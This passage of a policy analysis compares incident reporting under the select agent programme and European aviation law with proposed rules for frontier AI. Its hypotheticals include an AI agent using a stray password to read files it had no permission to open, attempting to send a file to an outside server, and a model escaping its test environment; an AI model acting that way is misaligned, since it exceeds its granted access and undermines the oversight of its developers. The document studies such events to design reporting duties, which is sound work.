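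Form 3 itself, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft of a Select Agent or Toxin*, requires more detail. Registered laboratories file it through the programme's online system, according to the programme's *APHIS/CDC Form 3* page. The official enters the time of the incident and the date of his call, rates the severity on a four-step scale from negligible to high, and gives the room's biosafety level. In the section on releases, he ticks the box for a failure of protective equipment, then states what the researcher was wearing, how far the agent spread, how many people it may have reached and what medical care they received.

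Respondents can answer yes, no or "not currently known" when asked whether the release led to an infection. After seven days, "not currently known" will often be the accurate answer, because some of the listed pathogens take weeks to cause symptoms.

The official also states on the form whether the laboratory has opened an internal investigation, what root causes it has found and what it has changed. Here he might tick the boxes for removing faulty equipment and for retraining. He attaches a timeline without personal details and signs below a warning that knowingly making a false statement can lead to a fine or prison. The government estimates that the form takes an hour on average, including gathering the information.

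Form 3 has boxes for the date of the incident and the date of the notification, but none for the date of discovery, which is when the duty to report begins. If the two dates are three weeks apart, only the timeline attached to the form can show whether the laboratory took that long to discover the incident or to report it once discovered. An AI incident form should have boxes for all three dates.

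### The programme's record

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received no reports of theft, nine of loss and 273 of release. None of the releases led to an illness, a death or any spread beyond a laboratory.

Of the nine losses, eight were record-keeping problems, such as vials that someone had used or destroyed without updating the inventory. In the ninth case, the laboratory found its missing material after the FBI had been told. The missing vial in the opening example of the technician and the freezer is therefore typical. The FBI also heard about two cases in which a laboratory found select agents that were outside its registered space or not listed in its inventory.

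Unregistered laboratories filed 190 of the 273 release reports. Many of these probably involved work on an open bench with a diagnostic sample that later turned out to contain a select agent, which the programme lists as an example of a release. In all, 945 people received medical monitoring or treatment after a release, and 876 of them were at unregistered laboratories. A reporting duty limited to registered organisations would not have covered most of these cases.

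The programme agreed with the reporting laboratories that 42 of the releases carried little or no risk of exposure. Laboratories evidently report some doubtful cases and let the government assess them, as a regulator would want.

Reports of theft, loss or release used to be much rarer. HHS and USDA told Congress that they had received 83 between February 2003 and the end of 2006, or about 21 a year. In 2024 there were 282. Laboratories probably used to leave many incidents unreported, since they are unlikely to have become thirteen times as careless, particularly as the number of registered organisations has mostly fallen since 2015. More reporting by hospitals and other unregistered laboratories may account for part of the rise.

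In July 2026, the newest report listed in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* was the 2024 report, published in September 2025. Its figures reflect the older list of agents, since a revised list took effect on 16 January 2025. The programme continued to issue inspection reports in 2025 despite a lapse in appropriations at both departments.

### Texas A&M: a university that knew and did not report

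On 9 February 2006, a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University helped with an experiment on *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a flu-like and sometimes serious disease. She was an expert on tuberculosis and wore the protective equipment required for tuberculosis work, including glasses that did not fit tightly. While she cleaned the test chamber, *Brucella* entered her body through her eyes.

Nobody noticed the worker's exposure when it happened. CDC staff made a routine inspection 13 days later and had no way of knowing about it, according to *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, testimony by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The worker fell ill more than six weeks after the exposure, and her doctor first thought she had flu. A state laboratory confirmed brucellosis on 16 April. The duty to notify begins on discovery, so it did not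 apply until someone realised what had happened.

The university reported the infection about a year after it occurred, according to the Dallas Morning News (2007). Three more researchers tested positive in April 2006 for exposure to *Coxiella burnetii*, the cause of Q fever, and the university did not promptly report those cases either. In November 2006, GAO staff met with all the key officials who knew about the incidents and asked whether any workers had been exposed, but none of the officials disclosed an exposure.

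The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Austin, revealed the cases after obtaining the documents under freedom of information law. On 30 June 2007, CDC ordered Texas A&M to stop all work with select agents. It then sent 18 investigators, who found that three vials were missing and that unapproved people had had access to select agents in at least seven instances (CIDRAP News, *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab*, 2007).

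In February 2008 Texas A&M announced that it would pay $1 million, then the largest penalty for select agent violations. The rules allowed $500,000 per violation and the HHS inspector general's office (OIG) counted more than a dozen, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008), so the maximum was above $6 million. HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins* lists failure to report occupational exposures among the allegations and notes that parties to such settlements denied liability.

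The university said it had believed that only confirmed illnesses had to be reported. This is at least plausible for the Q fever cases, since GAO found confusion about how much evidence of exposure requires a report. But it does not excuse the failure to report the *Brucella* case, in which a worker had been seriously ill and a state laboratory had confirmed the cause.

GAO's account of the incentives is more convincing. A research institution that reports an accident risks bad publicity and closer scrutiny from its funding agencies, and people generally assume that an infected worker was at fault. At a congressional hearing in October 2007, a GAO official said that CDC inspectors depend on documents and honest reporting. Several witnesses, including the university's interim president, wanted a no-fault system in which staff and managers could report accidents without penalty, and one congressman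 cited aviation as proof that such a system works.

Public exposure may also have improved reporting. Edward Hammond, director of the Sunshine Project, told the hearing that the Texas A&M revelations had led to a spike in reports to CDC from other laboratories, according to CIDRAP News' *House committee airs safety concerns about biodefense labs* (2007). He had an interest in saying so, but the later growth in reports is consistent with his claim.

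### Dugway: a laboratory that did not know

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, supplied other laboratories with anthrax spores that it believed it had killed with radiation. On 22 May 2015 a private company told CDC that it had found live spores in a shipment, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). CDC traced the material to Dugway. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) reports that the site made 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world between 2004 and 2015.

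By July 2015 the Defense Department had tested 33 of the 96 batches in Dugway's stock and found live anthrax in 17, according to a department statement carried by U.S. Forces Korea. The shipments contained very low concentrations of spores and caused no known infections.

The Defense Department stopped producing, handling, testing and shipping inactivated anthrax while it reviewed what had gone wrong. The Army could not identify a single cause, but its investigators blamed senior managers for "a culture of complacency". Burns (2016) reported in *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax* that a brigadier general and 11 others faced possible punishment. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the department's select agent laboratories had been inspected irregularly or not at all.

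At Texas A&M, a bolder official or a heavier fine might have produced a prompt report. Neither would have helped at Dugway, where staff believed the spores were dead. The reporting deadline starts only when someone discovers the problem, and at Dugway nobody did for more than a decade. The warning came from a customer that tested what it had received.

### Model weights as a controlled item

Wei and Heim left select agents out of their comparison of reporting systems, so the case for this approach has to be based on the biological rules themselves. A developer would treat the weights of a dangerous model much as a laboratory treats a vial of anthrax. It would know where the copies were and control who had access to them. It would also tell the government immediately if a copy was stolen or went missing, or if the model got out, even if nobody had been hurt.

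The European Code already works this way for stolen weights, though with a five-day deadline, while the two state laws require a report only after a death or an injury.

The argument for immediate notice is strongest for theft, because a warning is most useful while the thief is still setting up hardware, getting the model running and perhaps removing its safeguards. The FBI could start tracing the intruder, and other developers could check whether the same method had worked on them. Theft passes the NRC staff's test for reactor events, since the government would act on the news that day.

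The reporting burden would also be small if AI reports were as infrequent as those in the select agent programme. That programme had 230 registered organisations and almost 9,000 approved people, and it received nine reports of theft or loss in a year.

But the law first has to say which models it covers. The select agent list names pathogens such as *Francisella tularensis*. No equivalent list exists for dangerous AI models, and each possible substitute has a flaw. The computing threshold in SB 53 is easy to check but measures the size of a training run, not what the model can do. Capability thresholds measure the right thing, but each developer sets its own. A government body could test models and publish the names of those it considered dangerous, which would come closest to the select agent list. However, it would have to work much faster than the select agent programme, which can take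 five years to approve a registration.

A notification law could adopt the list, the responsible official and the inventory without requiring a licence to train a model. Regulators would then know less before an incident than select agent officials, who know what each laboratory holds. But registration before possession is a far heavier requirement than a duty to report, and legislators can decide on it separately.

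The select agent rule on theft fits stolen model weights well. Form 3 lists three types of theft: forced entry, access by or with the help of an insider, and unauthorised access. All three apply unchanged to a data centre. A developer could also supply most of the required facts: which model was stolen, when the intruder was in the system, which servers were accessed, and which police force the developer has called.

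The question about quantity fits AI less well. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a developer can't notice a theft the way a lab notices a missing vial and has to detect it from access logs and network traffic. The biological rule requires a theft to be reported even if the material is recovered, which makes even more sense for AI because the thief may have made another copy. Legislators would also have to decide whether stealing part of the weights counts, and whether the statute covers someone who trains an imitation on the model's answers without obtaining the weights.

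**Loss.** Like a missing vial, a copy of a model's weights is lost when the developer cannot account for it. For example, a contractor might be unable to prove that it deleted the weights it received for testing, or a drive might be missing from a decommissioned server. Even if nobody stole the copy, the developer no longer knows who could run the model.

Loss is harder to apply to model weights than theft. A developer serving many customers loads the same weights onto many machines and removes them as demand changes. It may also keep earlier versions from training and compressed versions that are cheaper to run. If the law required an immediate report whenever the count of copies was off by one, most reports would concern bookkeeping, as they do in biology, and there could be far more than nine. A narrower rule would require a report only when a copy leaves the developer's secured systems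 and the developer can't locate it or confirm that it was deleted.

Bacteria multiply, so the contrast between biological stocks and software is smaller than it looks. A dishonest researcher could grow a new culture from a vial and put the vial back, and the inventory would still balance. GAO concluded in 2009 that biological stocks were hard to control with the technology available. The select agent rules therefore already govern something that people can copy, though far more slowly than software. A larger objection to the whole model is that custody rules may not cope with the speed at which software can be copied.

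The nearest AI equivalent of a release is a model that acts outside the environment its developer permits it to operate in. Form 3 distinguishes between an agent that escapes the cabinet, one that gets beyond the laboratory and one that leaves the building. An AI form could likewise distinguish between a model that breaks out of its test environment, one that reaches the developer's other systems and one that reaches someone else's computers.

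The biological rule also draws attention to the people a release may have exposed. After the 2024 releases, laboratories provided medical monitoring or treatment to 945 people, none of whom fell ill. An AI rule could similarly require the developer to warn the owners of any outside systems the model had reached, so they could check for damage.

The barrier is harder to define for AI. A pathogen outside the cabinet has physically moved, but a model can act on a computer in another country while its weights stay on the developer's server. The rule would have to cover what the model does as well as where its weights are. For the many AI systems with legitimate access to the internet and to customers' files, the only barrier is a set of permissions, which may be vague. A developer would need to write down in advance what each model may access. Even then, immediate reports should probably cover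 only breaches that reach other people's systems. Smaller ones, such as a model opening the wrong folder, should probably go in a periodic summary, because reporting each one immediately might take up too much of the agency's time.

The select agent rules have no good counterpart to the deliberate publication of model weights. A laboratory may not give a select agent to whoever asks, but some developers let anyone download their models. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot contain them, and the concepts of theft and loss no longer usefully apply. A custody rule could cover only unpublished models, or it could forbid the publication of listed ones. Such a ban would go well beyond notification and should not be introduced indirectly through the definition of "release".

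**Failed inactivation.** Dugway suggests a fourth case. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or try to remove its dangerous knowledge, and then distribute it as safe. If a customer later found a way to restore the ability, everyone with a copy would have a dangerous model they had believed was harmless. Form 3 has a box for inactivation failure, and an AI form should have one too.

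The select agent programme will exempt a weakened strain from the rules, but only on request, and it publishes each exemption so that other laboratories can rely on it. USDA's side of the programme received one new request in 2024 and turned it down. A similar procedure for AI would require a developer to show someone else its evidence that a model was no longer dangerous. The laboratory at Dugway checked the results of its own method, though it had more reason than anyone to believe the method worked.

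An AI law should also extend the duty to report beyond the developer. Cloud companies, contractors and large customers may be the first to find a stolen copy or a failed safeguard, but the two state laws don't require them to report it unless they are frontier developers. The select agent rule requires anyone who discovers a theft, loss or release to report it, whether or not they are registered.

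## The aviation model: reporting many occurrences to learn from them

The select agent programme received 282 reports of loss and release in 2024. European aviation authorities added 291,458 reports to their shared database in 2019, or about 800 a day, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021). The aviation system does not require anyone to investigate each report as thoroughly as CDC investigated Texas A&M, which would be impossible at this volume.

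Fatal aviation accidents are now too rare in Europe for regulators to learn all they need from them, but smaller events often precede such accidents. If authorities collect and compare enough reports of these events, they may find a hazard before it kills anyone. This depends on thousands of people reporting what went wrong, including their own mistakes, so the law that requires the reports also protects the people who make them.

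### Who must report, and what

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) has applied since November 2015. It covers accidents and also lesser events that could become dangerous if nobody corrects them. Passengers would never notice many of these lesser events.

A reactor operator reports as a company. In European aviation, the duty falls first on individuals:

- the pilot in command or, if the pilot cannot report, the next crew member in the chain of command;
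- people who design, manufacture, maintain or modify aircraft and their parts;
- people who certify that an aircraft is airworthy or release it to service;
- air traffic controllers and flight information officers;
- people who work on safety management at an airport;
- people who install, maintain or check air navigation equipment;
- ground handlers, including those who fuel, load, de-ice and tow aircraft.

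A second regulation lists, in five annexes, the occurrences that these people must report. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference library, summarises the annexes in its entry *Regulation 376/2014*. They cover the operation of aircraft, technical faults and maintenance, air navigation services, airports and ground handling, and (in a shorter list) gliders, balloons and other simple aircraft. Reportable occurrences include near collisions, fuel problems, crew illness, structural defects and mishandled cargo.

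The Commission can change the list without new legislation, as the NRC can change its list of reactor events.

Every organisation must also run a voluntary reporting system for hazards that are not on the list. Anyone can file a report, and there is no fixed deadline. Many national databases store voluntary and mandatory reports together, because the authorities would rather receive every report than argue about how to classify it.

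### From the cockpit to the central database

Suppose two airliners pass closer than the separation rules allow, as in the opening example. The captain of one must report it to her airline, which must report it to the national authority. Each report has its own deadline.

| Step | Deadline | Clock start |
|---|---|---|
| The captain reports to the airline | 72 hours | She becomes aware of the occurrence |
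| The airline reports to the authority | As soon as possible, and within 72 hours | The airline becomes aware of the occurrence |
| The airline sends any preliminary analysis and its planned action | 30 days | The captain's report |
| The airline sends its final analysis, where required | Three months, in principle | Notification of the occurrence |
| The authority copies the report to the European Central Repository | 30 days | The report's entry in the national database |

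If both use all the time they have, the authority hears about the event six days after the captain knew of it. The NRC would hear about a reactor trip within four hours. But aviation authorities rarely need to act the same day once the two aircraft have landed. Accidents and serious incidents fall under a separate regulation with its own notification duty.

The analysis deadlines apply only if the airline finds an actual or potential safety risk. The regulation does not specify whose notification starts the three-month period. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance on Reporting System Compliance with Regulation (EU) 376/2014* counts from the notice to the authority, which could add three days. That is a small difference over three months, but the same ambiguity would matter in a 24-hour rule.

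EASA considers an organisation "aware" of an event when someone in it recognises that the event belongs to a category that must be reported. If a computer collects flight data automatically, the 72 hours for reporting start when the person responsible for analysing the data detects the occurrence. The 72 hours therefore never start if an airline records a dangerous event but never examines the recording.

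Each organisation must appoint someone to handle reports independently, with safeguards for the identity of everyone involved. The airline decides what to fix, and the authority monitors the result. If the authority considers the response inadequate, it must ensure that the airline does more.

The repository is open to every aviation safety regulator and accident investigator in the Union. Airlines, manufacturers and researchers may request information, but mostly about their own equipment or field. They receive anything else only in aggregated or anonymised form unless they justify in writing why they need more. The public sees annual reviews of trends, and a national authority may choose to publish anonymised reports. European aviation limits access to its reports so that people will report candidly, whereas the NRC publishes its event notifications.

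### Scoring an occurrence by what could have happened

With 800 reports a day, authorities have to decide which ones to read closely. The European Risk Classification Scheme gives them a common method. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020), which has applied since January 2021, sets out the scheme.

The scheme scores each occurrence by the accident it could have led to, which may be far worse than what happened. The assessor first identifies that accident and determines how severe it would be. The assessor then estimates its probability by examining the barriers (the safeguards between the occurrence and the accident) and how effective each one was. Severity and probability together determine the occurrence's place in a matrix.

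For the two airliners, the potential accident is a mid-air collision. It would rank near the top of the severity scale because it would probably kill everyone on both aircraft. The probability depends on how the airliners came to miss each other. Suppose one barrier failed because the controller overlooked the conflict, but the next one worked because both crews followed cockpit alarm instructions, one to climb and the other to descend.

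Now suppose the alarm had not sounded, neither crew had seen the other aircraft, and the airliners had missed each other by luck. Nobody was hurt in either version, but the second should score much higher because no barrier remained. A truck that dents a parked airliner does more damage than either event, yet it would normally score lower if ground staff found the dent before take-off.

The airline proposes a score, and the authority reviews it, amends it if necessary and endorses it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) provides procedures for converting scores from two older methods, so companies that already used one of them did not have to abandon their work.

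### Just culture as law

Suppose the captain had misheard the controller and climbed to the wrong altitude. She would have broken a rule, and only she and her co-pilot would know why. Just culture is the principle that people like her should not be punished for honest errors, but should be for gross negligence or wilful violations. Regulation 376/2014 turns this principle into several legal protections.

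Her employer may not treat her worse because of what she reported. The state may not bring proceedings over an unintended breach that it learned of only from the report. Nobody may use the report against her in disciplinary or administrative proceedings that start for some other reason. The same protections cover her co-pilot and anyone else the report mentions. The national database must never contain their names.

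The protections do not apply to wilful misconduct. They also do not apply to "a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Ordinary carelessness therefore stays protected. According to the regulation's preamble, someone who had a duty to report and deliberately kept quiet should lose the protection and face a penalty.

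People who report honestly still face some risks. National criminal law takes precedence over the ban on state proceedings, so a prosecutor may still be able to act. The regulation does not stop injured passengers from suing. Authorities can also still take any action that safety requires, such as grounding a pilot who is unfit to fly.

The protection is weaker in practice than in law. Each member state must designate a body to enforce it and hear complaints from staff, but in 2021 the European Commission reported that 11 had not done so. At an industry workshop, only 4 of 31 participants knew whether their country had such a body. Only seven states had any arrangement between aviation authorities and the courts on the use of reports. In a small company, colleagues can often work out who made a report from the circumstances it describes, even if it doesn't name the person.

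The United States divides the same work among several systems. Federal rules require an aircraft's operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigator, immediately after an accident. Airlines report specified types of mechanical failure to the FAA in service difficulty reports. Pilots, controllers and others can report almost anything else to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has averaged about 40,000 reports a year.

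The FAA will generally waive the fine or licence suspension for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it to the NASA system within ten days. It won't do so if the violation was criminal or led to an accident. The American waiver rewards voluntary reports, while European law also protects people who make compulsory ones.

### The case for an AI version

Supporters of an aviation model for AI argue that if AI disasters are rare, no single developer will see enough of them to learn what causes them, but developers together may see many precursors. The California report on frontier AI policy and Gailmard and colleagues use part of this argument to call for adverse event reporting. The aviation model adds a shared database and legal protection for the people who report to such reporting.

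Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer gives an AI agent access to a test server. The next day she sees in the logs that the agent found a password she had left there and used it to read files it had no permission to open. The agent damaged nothing, so neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act is likely to require a report, unless the episode meets the narrow conditions for deception. She could delete the password and never mention it.

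Under a rule like the European one, she would be personally required to tell her company's safety staff within 72 hours, and her employer could not punish her for the mistake. The company would then pass the report on. If engineers at two other developers had also reported agents using stray passwords, an analyst could see that the problem was not specific to one company's model. Each company might have dismissed the event if it had seen only its own logs.

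SB 53 has a chapter protecting whistleblowers, who usually accuse an employer of wrongdoing. The engineer would instead be reporting her own error, perhaps at a company that has done nothing wrong. She needs protection from embarrassment and a bad performance review more than from retaliation for an accusation.

A personal duty to report might also have helped at Texas A&M. At least one of the officials who knew about the infections might have reported them if each had been personally liable for staying silent and protected from punishment for reporting. An AI law could place this duty on the people who test models, run agents, monitor their use and approve their release, as the aviation rule does for pilots, mechanics and controllers.

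The barrier method would also transfer well. If an agent tried to send a file to an outside server and a network rule blocked it, a safeguard worked, but if the attempt failed only because the server happened to be down, no safeguard was left to stop it. A harm trigger misses both events, while a risk score would put the second near the top of an analyst's list.

Wei and Heim doubted that competing AI developers would join a voluntary programme like NASA's. The European rule partly addresses this concern because it requires companies to report the listed occurrences. But a developer worried about its reputation could still send reports too vague to be useful.

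Anonymity would be harder to provide in frontier AI than in aviation. Europe has enough airlines that removing a carrier's name from a report often hides its identity. Few companies train frontier models, so a description of a new agent's behaviour might identify the developer to anyone in the industry, just as the facts of an incident identify the pilot in a small company. A receiving body could delay publication or combine several reports into one warning, but either would deprive other developers of some of the detail they need to check their own systems.

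### Reagan National: the data existed

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died, making it the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001. The jet was approaching the airport, and the helicopter was following a route that passed beneath the approach path.

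The risk of such a collision was visible in several sets of data. Jana Price, who had chaired the group that examined the safety data, presented the counts to the NTSB's board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026).

| Source | What it counted near the airport | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Reports made by people | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | More than 18 a year |
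| Collision avoidance systems in cockpits | Instructions to manoeuvre away from another aircraft | 15 a month |
| ARIA, an FAA risk tool that uses tracking data | Airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |
| PDARS, a system that uses radar data | Airplanes and helicopters within 1,000 feet | 65.6 a month |
| PDARS | Airplanes and helicopters within 500 feet | 5.6 a month |

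The PDARS figures imply about 67 encounters a year within 500 feet. Even if every report from a person described one of these, the reports would cover little more than a quarter of them. A system relying on those reports alone would have missed most of the closest encounters at one of the most closely watched airports in the country.

In March 2025, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy announced the best-known number from the case, 15,214 "close-proximity events" between October 2021 and December 2024. According to FlightGlobal, she said the data came from a voluntary safety reporting system. But 15,214 events over 39 months is 390 a month, exactly the ARIA rate, so automated tracking almost certainly produced the count. Many of these encounters were probably not near misses in the ordinary sense, because the threshold of one nautical mile is over 6,000 feet. Flying magazine reported that 85 were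 extremely close.

The tracking data showed how often aircraft came close, and people's reports explained why, which the data could not. The reports described complicated airspace, poor radio communication, one controller covering combined positions, and helicopters flying above the recommended altitude, all of which featured in the accident. An analyst with both sources would have had a good description of the danger.

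Nobody combined the systems' data in time, partly because each system had different rules on who could see it and partly because there was no standard definition of a close encounter. The first estimates after the crash conflicted with later ones. Broderick reported in *FAA Data Did Not Flag Midair Collision Risks Before DCA Accident* that one key FAA risk tool had found no near-midair collisions in Washington's airspace among more than 800 reviewable incidents over three years.

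The organisations that most needed the information often lacked it. Helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had set off collision alarms in airliners. The Army's safety system showed no accidents or near misses near the airport, although 49% of helicopters on the route had exceeded the route's altitude limits at least once. Few Army pilots used voluntary reporting systems. At the FAA's air traffic organisation, Price found that staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues. The United States had by then run a protected reporting system for almost fifty years, but people in some organisations still did not feel safe speaking up.

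Local controllers and helicopter operators had raised concerns about known areas of conflict, and a working group had proposed changes to the route, which the FAA did not adopt. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), which announced 74 findings and 50 recommendations, criticised the agency for failing to analyse the available data sufficiently or to take timely corrective action.

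The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its final ruling on probable cause with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. It also cites the agency's failures to review the route and the data and to act on recommendations, and an overreliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. It lists the lack of effective data sharing and analysis later, as a contributing factor. Even with a better database, the route would not have moved unless someone with authority had acted on the data.

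It is easy to judge the analysts unfairly after a crash, when investigators know which airport and route to examine. Before the crash, the same encounters were mixed in with data from every other busy airport. The European regulation's preamble recognises this problem and asks states not to prosecute officials whose reasonable assessments later prove wrong. But this difficulty is a weaker excuse at Reagan National than it might be elsewhere, because people who worked there had already pointed to the danger.

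The NTSB recommended that the FAA write an objective definition of a close encounter and keep a public database of them. It also asked the FAA to notify the parties involved in an event while the relevant data still exist. AI legislators could adopt both ideas. If developers define "unauthorised access by an agent" differently, their combined reports will produce totals as confusing as the early estimates from Washington. A company may also not know that an agent has entered its systems unless someone tells it.

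Like the FAA, frontier developers have far more machine records than human reports. Their logs can show every command an agent issues, and software can search them for listed events. An AI rule that copies EASA's approach to automated data should therefore also require developers to search their logs. Otherwise a developer could meet the reporting deadline by leaving its logs unread. A law could require developers to search for certain events at fixed intervals and record who reviewed the results.

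### Whether reporting lowers accident rates

The European regulation required the Commission to evaluate its effect on accidents. Consultants collected data from 2009 to 2015, projected the trends to 2019 as if the regulation had never existed, and compared the projections with what happened. They also used surveys, interviews and workshops.

As a result, annual reports to the central repository rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, well above the projection based on traffic growth. Reports also became about 10% more complete.

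The regulation's effect on accidents was unclear. The accident rate fell from 3.5 per million flights before the regulation to 1.3 afterwards, but it had been falling since 2014, before the regulation applied, and other safety measures were taking effect in the same years. The European Commission drew "no firm conclusions" on whether the regulation had achieved its overall objective, but concluded in the same passage that it had contributed to the decline "to some extent". The Commission's news release, European Commission (2021), omitted this uncertainty and presented a contribution to aviation safety as a finding.

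The evidence supports only a cautious claim about the regulation's effect on safety. Accidents are so rare that a few more or fewer can change the rate. The regulation applied to every member state at once, so there is no comparable group of European countries without it. Many airlines already had safety management systems that collected and analysed incidents, so it is hard to tell which fixes the regulation caused. The number of reports cannot be used to measure the number of hazards, because a rise may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that people have become more willing to report. Even the count of serious incidents peaked in 2016 because of changes in classification.

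Reporting may still prevent accidents, since an airline that learns of a faulty part from another airline's report will plausibly replace it. But AI legislators should not expect to learn from aviation how many lives a reporting law would save.

The regulation cost the industry about €15.3 million in 2018 and costs national authorities about €7.7 million a year. The consultants estimated benefits of €66.5 million for 2015 to 2019 and a benefit-cost ratio of 1.14. The Commission described this as "considerably more benefits than costs", which overstates a margin of 14%, especially as few companies answered the questionnaire about costs.

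The system was weakest after a report arrived. Authorities told the evaluators that collecting and processing reports left little time to analyse them. This workload and the lack of a clear definition of "analysis" limited the number of corrective actions member states took. Of 25 industry representatives at one workshop, 23 found it unclear what the authorities did with their reports. The lack of feedback also discouraged people from submitting more reports.

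An AI reporting body would face the same pressure, probably with fewer trained analysts at the start. It could begin with a short list of precursors, expand the list only as fast as its staff could read the reports, and tell each reporter what came of the report. It should also count how many reports led a developer to change something. At the European industry workshop, fewer than half of the participants had made a preventive or corrective change because of their analyses. A regulator can count such changes within a year, but might wait decades for enough serious AI accidents to show a trend.

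## The case against copying these regimes for AI

Anyone who borrows a reporting rule from another industry assumes that AI resembles that industry in whatever makes the rule work. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, bases this comparison on the scale of possible harm. He calls nuclear power, aviation, risky life science research and frontier AI "security-critical" because the worst events in each could kill thousands of people within months. He concludes that the incident regimes of the other three are promising templates for AI.

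A similar potential death toll is not enough reason to copy these regimes for AI, because it does not show whether anyone would notice an early warning or could act on it. Sceptics can point to four relevant differences: AI developers hold no licence, nobody has decades of experience with AI failures, software has no fixed location, and an AI model may hide what it did.

### The "normal technology" position

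The best-known sceptics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is a general-purpose technology whose effects will spread gradually, like those of earlier technologies. They reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models. They prefer resilience, meaning preparing society to limit harm whatever its source.

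But they do not oppose reporting. They list adverse event reporting, early warning systems and whistleblower protection among the policies that would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. They also think nuclear power, rather than nuclear weapons, is the right comparison for AI accidents.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), by the same two authors, describes three signs that a government intervention is extraordinary. Such an intervention restricts an activity before any harm has been shown, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. Notification scores low on all three. A developer that reports a stolen copy of its weights can go on selling the model, and elected legislatures enacted the duties in California and New York.

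*AI Is Not Normal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's premise. It argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this would not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. It also allows that their policy conclusions may be correct. The dispute matters much more for licensing than for notification, which both sides could accept.

Most published criticism of the nuclear comparison also has a different target. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. The critics Hatz cites mostly object to arms control and to an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. She finds the newer work on domestic safety rules "quite optimistic".

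Hatz argues that comparing nuclear technology with AI can be useful even where the two differ. For example, the comparison can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. But she accepts that a policy can be transferred directly only if the technologies are closely similar, so her argument gives little help to a legislator who wants to copy section 50.72.

### Developers hold no licence

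A reactor operator needs a licence, an airline needs a certificate, and a laboratory that keeps anthrax needs a registration. Each can lose its permission to operate if it hides something serious. Most AI developers have no such permission to lose. A developer that hides an embarrassing incident therefore risks only a fine, and sceptics can argue that a fine won't make developers report honestly.

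The Texas A&M case gives this argument some support, because CDC's order to stop all select agent work probably hurt the university more than the $1 million it later paid. The incident provisions in California and New York include no power to order work stopped.

The fines have also shrunk. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis for the California Assembly. The New York bill originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the AI Alliance's *RAISE Act Campaign* page. The amended law allows $1 million and $3 million. The smallest developer that either state can fine has $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that.

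But a legislature can impose a duty to report without a licensing system. SB 53 already does, and the select agent rules extend the duty to unregistered laboratories, which filed most of the release reports in 2024. Those laboratories had no registration to lose, but many had probably found a pathogen in a patient's sample through no fault of their own, so they had little reason to keep quiet. Their reports show that the duty can work on unlicensed organisations, but not that such organisations will admit to something shameful.

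Licensing also teaches the regulator about what it regulates, for example through a plant's safety analysis. Ortega proposes a substitute, a "national security case" that a developer would have to write before releasing a model. It would present specific claims, each backed by evidence, to show that the model poses no unacceptable danger. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no cybersecurity training find and exploit a software flaw in realistic conditions. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours.

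A notification rule can therefore work without a licence, but it has to be designed differently. Legislators would have to replace the threat of losing a licence with larger penalties, and the licence file with documents that developers must submit. They could also give an agency the power to halt a model, but that is a separate decision. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that licensing would lead to approvals for every release and limits on publishing research. Anyone who shares that fear has a good reason to want stronger penalties in the notification law.

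### Nobody has decades of AI failures to learn from

To write a list of reportable events, a regulator has to know which small events tend to come before large accidents. Aviation authorities learned this from decades of crashes and near collisions, and reactor engineers from decades of operation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that sound estimates of risk are based on either similar past events, such as the car accidents that insurers study, or a precise model, such as the mathematics of poker, and that neither exists for AI risk.

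If they are right, a broad reporting trigger for AI would bring in reports of little value, and a narrow one would rest on guesses about which events matter. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation can fix categories too early, while the technology and its suppliers are still changing.

The history of the reactor rule provides a partial answer. When the NRC wrote its first list after Three Mile Island, it had very few serious accidents to generalise from, but it did have engineering models. Ortega cites a 1975 NRC study that estimated the worst reactor accident would kill 3,000 people soon afterwards and up to 60,000 later from cancer. The analysts had to calculate these figures because no such accident had ever happened, so in Narayanan and Kapoor's terms the NRC had the model but not the past events. AI regulators have less to work with than the NRC did in 1980.

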